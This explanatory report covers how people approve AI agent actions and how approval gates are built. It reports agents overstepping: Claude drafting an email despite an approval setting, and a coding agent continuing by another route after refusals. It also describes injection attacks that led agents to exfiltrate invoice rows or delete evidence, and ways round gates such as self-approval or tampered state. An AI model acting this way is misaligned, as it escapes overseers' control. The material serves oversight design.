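A clerk who tells an agent to "pay the attached invoice" is asking it to use the account number in that invoice. Fraudsters sent false invoices long before offices had agents, and nothing in the document can prove that the account number is right. An approval screen could show that the number came from the email, but the firm still needs to check it another way, such as against its own supplier records or by calling the supplier on a phone number it already had.

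## How well do people judge the actions they are asked to approve?

Many safeguards rely on a person to approve an action. CaMeL's interpreter prompts the clerk about an unfamiliar address, and Claude asks before sending an email unless someone has changed its settings. These checks protect the firm only if the clerk correctly judges which requests to approve.

### A simulated day with seven unrequested actions

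In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry, so they probably resemble the clerk more than programmers do. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same scripted day, in which it sorted an inbox and calendar, got the participant to the airport and finished planning a trip.

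The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for these tasks, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the participant's bank transactions to help with a budget. Yan compared three ways of supervising the assistant:

- **Approving everything:** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** a model allowed eight routine actions and left ten for the participant to decide. 44 people worked this way.
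- **Own rules:** 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

The automated reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, so the result for that group measures how people decide after a filter has removed some routine requests. It doesn't test whether a model can block overreach by itself.

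| | Approving everything | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and decisions | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan found that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The 20.1-point difference amounts to about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person in a single day.

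The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time. The adjusted saving compared with approving everything was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow over a longer period, because people write the rules only once.

### Why people's own rules blocked the least

The 35 people in the own-rules group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the agent is about to act, even though it looks like a cautious middle option.

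Across the group, the assistant attempted 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The assistant asked participants about the other 199, and they approved 133. Most of the overreach that went ahead therefore did so because a participant approved it when asked.

| Unrequested action | Approved when approving everything | Approved with automated review | Approved under an "ask" rule |
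|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88.2%) | 37 of 44 (84.1%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 22 of 44 (50.0%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 16 of 44 (36.4%) | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (20.6%) | 13 of 44 (29.5%) | 15 of 31 (48.4%) |
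| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 17 of 44 (38.6%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 19 of 44 (43.2%) | 17 of 23 (73.9%) |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The last column exaggerates the difference because it leaves out people who had chosen "never", who were probably the most cautious. But their omission can't fully explain the difference, because the 39.6% blocking rate counts everyone in the group and is still the lowest. Yan's data do not show why people approved more under their own rules. Writing rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

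In the private-information category, both actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Those 23 didn't know what the assistant would try later, so keeping the choice open was reasonable, but most of them then approved the overreach.

Not every approval was a mistake. A traveller may want $12 insurance, and agreeing to it authorises the purchase. Approvals that contradicted people's earlier answers are better evidence of poor judgement. Before the task, Yan asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in the own-rules group had answered "never" and was later asked to approve the matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but it's unlikely that all did.

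Participants in all three groups also reported a strong sense of control, although one group blocked far less than the others. A firm will therefore learn little about how much control its staff have over their agent by asking whether they feel in control.

The study was only a short simulation, with no real money or private data at stake. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but then recruited more people for the own-rules group alone. The extra recruitment probably did not create the result, since the gaps were larger in the original sample (25.0 and 19.0 points). However, that sample had only 16 people in the own-rules group.

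Yan compared several outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance. After Yan corrected for this, the difference between people's own rules and approving everything remained statistically significant, but the difference between their own rules and automated review did not. Yan also set the category of each action in advance, so the results don't depend on the software for classifying tools, which Yan built and tested separately.

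### When the prompt leaves out the effect

Fatigue probably explains little of this, because Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average. People with automated review also saw eight fewer prompts than people who approved everything, yet they blocked no more overreach.

A prompt can also leave out the information a person needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the clerk's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A malicious note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks whether it may send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the prompt reveals that the file contains the full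 rows.

In the experiment, 20 volunteers who saw ordinary prompts of this kind approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones. Another 20, whose screen also showed the original restriction, the file's history and the combined effect, approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that many bad approvals come from missing information rather than laziness.

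Programmers have the same problem when they approve commands. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study by Salerno, Gao and colleagues, combined interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 31.8% said they check which file a request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. In the `report.csv` example, these are the parts that look harmless.

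Seeing an agent's reasoning doesn't necessarily help people judge its actions, because they may not read all of it. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of it because of time, fatigue or too much information.

### Habit and deadlines

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to a signal after seeing it many times. A clerk who has approved 30 harmless drafts expects the next one to be harmless too. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring".

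In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the true share is higher, since people may not notice or admit the change. They recruited respondents through professional contacts and online communities, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about agents.

In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent that asked for permission. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

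This fits habituation, though testers who had already seen 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also used the result to support making automated review the default in its coding agent, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. But 13.6% is so low that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

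Companies that sell agents now treat approval fatigue as a security risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both called it a core vulnerability in a US government consultation. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately. For example, a malicious email might lead the clerk's agent to request approval for a dozen harmless actions before a harmful one.

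Deadlines make careless approval more likely. One practitioner who had three hours to deliver some work said they decided not to read anything the agent produced. Another objected that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

The clerk faces the same trade-off. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33.2 seconds with the fullest screen. At those speeds, 40 approvals a day would take about 11 or 22 minutes. The clerk can spare that time on a quiet day, but will be tempted to skip the reading at the end of the month. A firm adds to the temptation if it counts only how many supplier emails the clerk clears.

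### Trusting the agent too much

People also tend to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, which researchers call automation bias. A related effect is anchoring, where the first answer a person sees influences their own judgement. Mitchell and colleagues apply both ideas to people who oversee agents. If the clerk reads in a draft that the firm owes €840 before opening the invoice, the clerk may try to confirm that figure rather than work out the amount.

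The effect may grow with use. Mitchell and colleagues recount the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are to step in. A clerk who stops writing to suppliers may forget which ones have special terms, and then be unable to spot a draft that gets them wrong.

Trusting an agent is most dangerous when an attacker has already misdirected it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice such an attack. They recruited 303 people, most of them frequent users of AI, and gave each three of nine tasks with a compromised agent. In the email task, a malicious message made the agent reply with private information and then delete the evidence. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about deception, and afterwards asked them whether anything had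 seemed unusual.

When the only warning came at the start, 8.6% of people noticed something. The rate was 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious.

The alerts helped most when people could check the output easily. The interrupting alert raised the rate from 6.3% to 40% on a task about cover letters, but only from 9.3% to 15% on the email task. Even when an alert makes the clerk stop, the clerk still has to work out what is wrong with the email.

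People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. An approval prompt might reassure a clerk in the same way.

Confidence did not predict who would notice, and technical expertise didn't seem to help. With the notice alone, 6.8% of technical professionals noticed, compared with 9.6% of other participants. That difference is only a few people, so it is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that expertise makes people more vulnerable.

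The exact percentages may be unreliable, because Li and colleagues give the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. Their participants worked alongside an agent rather than approving its actions one by one, so the study is better evidence of how easily people miss a compromised agent than of how often they would approve a particular harmful request.

### What a 97% approval rate means

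Users of Claude Code approve nearly everything it asks to do. The approval rate was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and 97% in the company's August figures. Most of the requests may be appropriate, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading them.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 970 are proper and 30 are not. A careful clerk refuses exactly those 30 and has an approval rate of 97%. A careless clerk who refuses 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but approves about 29 of the improper ones. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a clerk is protecting the firm.

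A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that people have become careless, that the agent has improved, or that the software has stopped asking about some kinds of action. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which shows that they are willing to reject some requests. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the comparison doesn't prove that they should refuse more individual actions.

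To judge the reviewer, a firm needs to know which requests were improper. The table compares three tests that did.

| Test | How common improper requests were | Share that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving everything | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Anthropic's paid testers | One per session, among many others | 13.6% |

People did worst in the test where improper requests were rarest. The tests differed too much in their tasks and participants to prove that rarity was the cause, but the result is consistent with habituation. Improper requests in that test were also closest to being as rare as they would be in a working office. If the clerk's agent oversteps on one email in a hundred, the clerk will see long runs of proper requests, so the 59.6% in Yan's study may be too optimistic.

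Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at Claude Code before automated review was available. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

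Anthropic thinks this shows that people have switched to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). But an agent that runs without approval also has more chances to do something that needs interrupting. Also, the users who reach 750 sessions are probably those who were happiest with the agent from the start.

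Repeated approval is also poor evidence of what someone wants. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns permissions from past clicks, because the clicks may reflect fatigue or a deadline. For example, the software might permanently allow the agent to reply to suppliers because the clerk approved 50 replies without reading them.

### What a person still adds

People in these studies missed many actions they should have stopped, but they also caught many. Without an approval step, all seven unrequested actions in Yan's simulation would have gone ahead. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 142 of 238 instances of these actions. They also let through 94.1% of the actions that the task required, so they weren't simply refusing whenever they felt unsure.

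They also distinguished between actions. Among people who approved everything, 88.2% allowed the call to the airport, but only 20.6% allowed the public post about travelling. That difference is sensible, since the post could tell strangers that a home is empty. In the practitioner survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, but Yan's participants behaved similarly.

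A person may also know things the agent cannot find out. Suppose Northgate's owner agreed by phone yesterday to wait until Friday for the €840. Nothing in the mailbox records the call, so if a draft promises payment today, neither the agent nor an automated reviewer with the same records can detect the error. The clerk, who knows about the call, can spot it in a few seconds.

A person can also have authority that a model lacks. A model may predict whether the firm would offer an unhappy supplier a goodwill payment, but it can't make that decision for the firm. Requiring approval lets someone with that authority refuse the payment, even when the agent's reasoning is sound.

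Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes automated review as "arguably a regression" for users who check every action carefully. When the company made automated review the default for most of its plans in August, it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is more persuasive because the company was arguing for fewer approval prompts.

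Mitchell and colleagues object that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that developers leave most of the work of oversight to users who lack the means to do it. The evidence supports both points. Their objection is a strong argument against asking the clerk to approve every search and label, but a weaker one against asking about the few actions that commit the firm's money or reputation, where a refusal matters most.

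When a person refuses a request, the agent may look for another way to finish the task. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If the clerk refuses to let the agent email the price agreements to Northgate, the agent might share the folder instead, unless the software treats the refusal as covering both actions.

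## What makes an approval step binding?

An approval step is binding only if the software can't carry out the action without approval. An agent instructed to "ask before sending" may do so every time, but it can still send without asking. An approval gate prevents this because it is a check outside the model that holds the action until an authorised person releases it.

Users can't always tell from the settings whether an approval step is binding. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June. With the email permission set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed the label `approvalRequired: false` on the tool call, and when the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They concluded that a model had reviewed the action in the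 user's place, and found no way to prevent this except by removing the tool. They couldn't inspect Claude's internal code, and Anthropic has since changed the approval settings.

An approval step is binding only if it covers every way an agent can take an action. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that its permissions covered, but its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, had no such permissions and could open Gmail without asking.

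### The steps of an approval gate

Suppose the agent drafts an email to Northgate Paper promising to pay the €840 on Friday, attaches `statement.pdf`, and tries to send the email.

1. Intercept the call. The agent calls `send_message`, and the gate stops the call before it reaches Gmail.
2. Fix the exact arguments. The gate saves its own copy of the recipients (including Cc and Bcc), the subject, the text and the attached file. It then calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of these change.
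3. Show them. The clerk sees the saved copy and can open the attachment.
4. Authenticate the approver. The clerk logs in with a credential that the agent can't use, and the gate checks that the firm lets this person approve this kind of email.
5. Record the decision. The gate stores the fingerprint with the clerk's identity, the decision, the time and an expiry time.
6. Recheck that nothing has changed. Immediately before sending, the gate calculates the fingerprint of the outgoing email and compares it with the approved one.
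7. Execute once. The gate marks the approval as used, then sends the email.
8. Refuse in every other case. If the approval is missing, expired or already used, or the fingerprints differ, the gate sends nothing.

Suppose the clerk approves the email, and two minutes later the agent reads another message and rewrites the draft to promise payment today. The new text has a different fingerprint, so the gate blocks it and the clerk has to review the new version. The gate also blocks the email if the agent adds a Bcc recipient or swaps the statement for another file with the same name.

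Alternatively, the gate can ignore the altered draft and send its own saved copy. This is simpler, but it isn't enough for every action. If the agent wants to change a cell in a live spreadsheet, the gate also has to check that the cell still holds the value the clerk saw.

The fingerprint has to cover an item's contents as well as its name. Otherwise, a clerk who approves "send draft 118" is approving whatever that Gmail draft contains when it is sent. File names and links to shared documents have the same problem, because the contents can change after approval.

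An approval can also become outdated while the email stays the same. If Northgate cancels the invoice at eleven, the email the clerk approved at ten still matches its fingerprint but is now wrong. Giving approvals a short expiry time makes it less likely that such an email is sent.

The gate marks the approval as used before it sends the email. Otherwise, if Gmail accepts the email but its confirmation gets lost, the gate could try again and send the email twice. *Agenra* (2026), a language for specifying what agents may do, prevents this by making each approval valid for one call, even if the call fails. The clerk may then have to check the sent folder and approve the email again. This is inconvenient, but when the call makes a payment, it is much better than paying twice.

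In Agenra, an approved call must still pass the firm's other rules. A theorem states that every protected call has consumed a previously unused approval for that exact operation and those exact arguments. The theorem applies when the software makes the call and doesn't cover what Gmail does afterwards. Such guarantees are rare. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found none with formally verified enforcement.

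### An approval the agent can't give itself

An approval step is useless if the agent can approve its own requests. An agent that controls the clerk's browser can click "approve" on a web page, and one that works in the clerk's mailbox may be able to answer an approval email. Typing "yes" in the conversation is also weak if the model interprets the answer, because the model also reads suppliers' emails there and could mistake a line in one of them for the clerk's approval. The clerk could instead approve emails on a phone the agent can't access.

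Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two ways for a connector to get input from the user during a call. In form mode, the agent's application shows a form and returns the answer, so the connector relies on the application to report the user's choice accurately. In URL mode, the application asks the user for permission to open a separate web page. It must open the page in a way that prevents both the application and the model from reading the page or what the user enters.

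The connector must also check that whoever opens the page is the person the request was for. Otherwise an attacker could start a request and trick someone else into completing it. The protocol requires URL mode for passwords and payment credentials but not for approving an email, though a developer could use it for that.

In URL mode, an "accept" response from the application means only that the user agreed to open the page. A connector that treated that response as approval would send the email before the clerk had read it. The page offers little protection if it opens in a browser that the agent controls.

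The gate must also be the only component that holds the sending token, or the agent can bypass the gate by calling Gmail directly. *aiAuthZ* (2026) goes further by keeping both the authorisation decision and all credentials off the agent's machine. It also verifies which person sent each message to the agent, which stops some impersonation attempts that a check on the action alone would miss.

The clerk also needs to see the action the software recorded, not just the agent's description of it. If the agent writes the approval prompt, it could describe the email as "a short reply to Northgate" and leave out that the firm's price agreements are attached. The gate should fill the approval screen from its saved copy of the action and label any explanation from the agent as the agent's own. Research cited by Hossain and colleagues has found that the action a person approves can differ from the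 action the software executes.

### When a permitted email completes a forbidden task

An approval prompt can be accurate and still omit the reason a request should be refused. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only invoice totals, but the agent puts full invoice rows in `report.csv` and, several steps later, asks to send it. The request could pass all eight steps of the gate because the user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is correct.

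A local violation is visible in the call itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. A reviewer can recognise a cumulative violation only by connecting the action to earlier steps.

The Cumulative Consent Ledger, a design published in November 2026, records the calls an agent actually makes and tracks which material went into each file. If the agent writes a file using invoice rows, the file keeps a link to those rows, and so does any copy of it. CaMeL and FIDES also track data, but the ledger presents the result in a form a person can read.

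When the agent asks to send `report.csv`, the screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons is a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries behind that statement. The screen doesn't label the send a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide.

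Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three other screens with 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with a short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Prompt with the exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
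| Exact arguments, original restriction and full log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

An approval step that shows a person the exact arguments and keeps those arguments from changing guarantees that the action carried out is the one they approved, but they may still approve the wrong action. People who saw the exact arguments still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests.

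Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The full log and the ledger contain the same facts, so comparing them shows whether the ledger's arrangement helps. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the approval rate for unsafe requests was an estimated 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger. But the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. When a violation depended on links across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. The ledger saved about five seconds per decision.

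The fuller screens may also make people refuse more legitimate requests. People with the ledger refused 14.2% of these requests, while people with the ordinary prompt refused 8.3%. The rates would probably be different in an office, because unsafe requests would be much rarer and people would have more time to become habituated.

In a second test, without human reviewers, the researchers used the ledger's monitor as a gate that blocked any action it classified as a violation or couldn't trace. It detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), including 95.0% of local ones and 86.2% of cumulative ones, and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 proper actions. Without its memory of earlier steps, the monitor detected only 20.0% of cumulative violations.

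The gate also cut the share of malicious runs in which an unsafe action went through, from 43.3% to 5.0% for an agent running Llama 3.1 8B and from 48.3% to 5.8% for one running Qwen3-8B. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Both models are small and much weaker than those in current products, and a more capable agent might find ways past the monitor.

The monitor also depends on a complete record. When part of the record was missing, it caught only 63.8% of cumulative violations. It also blocked whatever it couldn't trace, so the agent completed just 76.7% of its legitimate runs. A real office's record would have gaps like this if, for example, a colleague edited a file by hand. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending untraceable actions to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing, instead of blocking them silently.

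### What current frameworks provide

Several frameworks can pause a tool call and resume it after approval, but each leaves part of the gate to the developer.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, pauses the run when the model calls a tool that the developer has marked as needing approval. The SDK then returns the pending call with its arguments, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for Python. The developer's application can save the whole run, ask a person for approval and resume the run later.

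In Cloudflare's Code Mode, the model writes a short program that calls the tools. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, when the program reaches a call marked as needing approval, the software records the call and stops the program. After approval, it runs the program again from the start, reuses the results of earlier calls, and executes the approved one. Cloudflare still labelled Code Mode experimental in August 2026.

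Model Context Protocol lets the connector pause a call while a person decides. The protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* describes the method, which arrived in July 2026. The connector replies to the call with a question and a block of saved state. The agent's application collects the answer and repeats the call with the answer and the state attached. In many earlier designs, the connector kept a connection open while the person decided, so the approval could fail if the connection timed out.

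| Step | Cloudflare Code Mode | OpenAI Agents SDK | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept the call | Pauses calls the developer marks | Pauses calls the developer marks | Lets the connector pause; its developer decides when |
| Fix the arguments | Records the method and arguments | Saves the call and its arguments | Recommends putting a fingerprint of the arguments in the saved state |
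| Show them | Supplies them; the developer builds the screen | Supplies them; the developer builds the screen | Recommends that the application show them |
| Authenticate the approver | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Requires the connector to tie the request to a user |
| Record the decision | Logs calls; the developer adds who approved | Keeps the decision in the saved run; the developer adds a lasting log | Recommends that the application log tool use |
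| Recheck | Stops if the method or arguments differ | Left to the developer | Recommends rejecting a repeated call that doesn't match |
| Execute once | Does not repeat completed calls | Ties approval to one call; the developer must stop a saved run from resuming twice | Left to the connector's developer |
| Refuse if missing or expired | Waits for approval; the developer schedules expiry | Waits for approval; the developer adds expiry | Recommends a short expiry; the developer builds it |

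Code Mode covers the most steps, but its recheck compares only the arguments, not the files they refer to. Code Mode can't store an argument longer than a million characters, so Cloudflare suggests passing a reference such as a file path instead. If a developer does this with a large attachment, the path will still match after someone replaces the file. To detect the replacement, the developer has to add a fingerprint of the file's contents. Code Mode also keeps only about 50 finished runs by default, so a firm that needs a lasting record of approvals has to store its own.

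Identifying the approver takes more work. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes sample code for a separate approval feature that can wait months for a decision. The sample's approval function accepts whatever name the caller supplies, and its "Approve" button always supplies "admin". If a developer copied this unchanged, the log would list "admin" as the approver every time. Another sample requires several approvers and rejects a second approval under the same name, but one person could approve twice by supplying two names. These are teaching examples, and a real application would have to take the name from a verified login.

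An approval in OpenAI's toolkit normally covers one call. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for JavaScript describes an option, `alwaysApprove`, that keeps the same tool approved for the rest of the run, whatever arguments the agent gives it. If the clerk's application used this option for the Northgate email, the agent could then send any other email to anyone during that run without asking.

Developers can also write a rule that makes approval depend on the arguments in a tool call. In OpenAI's Python example, an email needs approval only if its subject contains the word "refund". The model writes the subject, so an email headed "Your money back" would go out without approval. A rule based on the recipient's address would be harder to avoid by accident.

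OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives stricter advice for cybersecurity agents, telling developers to show the reviewer the exact action, record decisions and outcomes, and refuse the action if the review times out. These measures are also sensible for an agent that emails suppliers, but the developer has to build them.

With Model Context Protocol, the saved state passes through the agent's software, which could alter it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a connector that asks before deleting three files. The software sends back state that skips the confirmation step and names a different file, which the connector then deletes. The protocol therefore requires connectors to protect the state against tampering, for example with a cryptographic signature, whenever the state affects what they are allowed to do. Körbächer adds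 that if an application can't show the confirmation question, the connector should refuse the action.

A signature protects only what the developer includes in it. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates an agent that asks to run a script on a company database. The approval expires after five minutes, and the connector blocks the request if the database name or script name changes. But the signature doesn't cover the script's contents, so someone could edit the script after the approval and keep its name.

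A firm that buys a finished agent usually can't inspect this code, but if the agent can send existing Gmail drafts, the clerk can test the approval step. The clerk asks the agent to send a draft to a test account, edits the draft in Gmail while the approval prompt is on the screen, and then approves. A binding approval step will either block the email or send the version it showed. If the edited version arrives, the approval covered only the draft's ID, not its contents.

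## Which actions can be left to standing rules or an automated reviewer?

An approval gate can hold every action an agent takes, but a clerk who has to approve every search and label will soon stop reading the requests. The firm therefore has to decide in advance which actions the clerk should review. It does this with standing rules, each of which sets whether the software allows a kind of action, forbids it or asks the clerk about it.

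*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common order for applying these rules. The software checks the forbid rules first, then runs whatever an allow rule covers, and sends everything else to a person. A forbid rule therefore overrides an allow rule that covers the same action. If no rule covers an action, for example because a connector has just added a new tool, the software asks the clerk.

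### Sorting the clerk's actions

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. In an office, damage depends largely on who sees the action, how sensitive the data is and how much money is involved. The table applies these tests to the clerk's agent, and its last column gives one reasonable set of rules for a small firm.

| Action | Can the clerk undo it? | Who else sees it? | Sensitive data | Money at stake | Rule |
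|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a supplier's email | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Little | None | Allow |
| Save a draft reply | Yes | Nobody | Little | None | Allow |
| Mark an invoice "queried" | Yes | Colleagues | Little | None | Allow |
| Mark an invoice "approved" | Only until someone pays it | Colleagues | Little | The whole invoice | Ask |
| Accept an invoice on a supplier's website | Usually | The supplier | Little | The whole invoice | Ask |
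| Send a reply to a supplier | No | The supplier | Varies | Whatever it promises | Ask |
| Open the payroll folder | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Staff pay | None | Forbid |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Only until the next payment | Nobody at first | Bank details | Every later payment | Forbid |

A reversible action can still need approval if someone outside the firm will see it. Suppose the firm disputes Northgate's invoice, and the agent marks it as accepted on Northgate's customer website. The clerk changes it back five minutes later, but the website has already notified Northgate's accounts team, which may treat the dispute as settled. The clerk now has to explain the mistake to Northgate.

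The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study seem to have made a similar distinction. They strongly wanted the agent to ask before it sent an email, but for the other four tasks, their average ratings for wanting to be asked were only 2.40 to 2.85 out of 5. The lowest was for checking which version of an assignment to submit, although the researchers had rated that task's stakes highest. The agent only identified the file, and the student could check it before acting. High stakes alone therefore didn't make students want an approval step, but the tasks differed in too many ways to show which feature did.

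One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused for a review. People who ask an agent to do a task may not feel that they have approved its last step.

An agent can take some actions without asking first, as long as it tells the user. Eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them. The file was harmless and easy to delete, so a one-line mention in the agent's answer would probably have been enough. The clerk's firm could also let the agent mark invoices as queried, as long as the agent then lists the changes.

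### Rules about tools and arguments

The table allows the agent to mark an invoice "queried" but not "approved", although both actions may use the same tool. A rule that covers only the tool's name can't make that distinction. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system whose rules also cover a call's arguments, the details the agent fills in. In simplified form, the clerk's firm might write:

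```text
forbid send_message    when attachment is "price-agreements.pdf"
allow  send_message    when "to" ends in "@ourfirm.example"
allow  update_invoice  when status is "queried"
```

The agent can email a colleague, but not with the price agreements attached, because Progent checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one. It can't mark an invoice "approved" or write to Northgate, because Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The firm can choose whether a blocked call ends the run, goes to the user for a decision, or returns an error so the agent can try something else.

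Two of these three rules contain mistakes. The first fails if the agent renames the file. The second checks only the "to" field, so an email to a colleague with an outsider in Cc would go out. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make errors when they write them by hand.

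Progent can also have a language model write rules for each task based on the user's request, then propose changes as the agent learns more. A malicious email could influence those proposals, so a program with no language model compares the old and new rules. It applies changes that only remove permissions and sends any change that adds one for approval. In tests on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, 6% of changes needed approval.

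With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The researchers had set Progent to approve every added permission, as a careless user might. The initial rules alone, which the model wrote before the agent read any outside text, cut the rate to 2.5%. Most of the protection therefore came from limiting the agent to what the request seemed to need.

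Some rules have to depend on what the agent has already found. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". Nobody can name the payee or the amount in advance. Sapien, a system built at Google, can require the agent to read the list of transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list. This check would block a payment to a fraudster's account number found in an email, but it could still allow a refund to the wrong person if several people sent money last week.

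Sapien writes its rules from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent starts. To test the rules, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and worked out which attacks the rules would still permit. The rules would block 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where a plain list of allowed tools would block about half as many. These figures aren't comparable with Progent's 1.0%, which counts attacks that succeeded against an agent that could also resist them.

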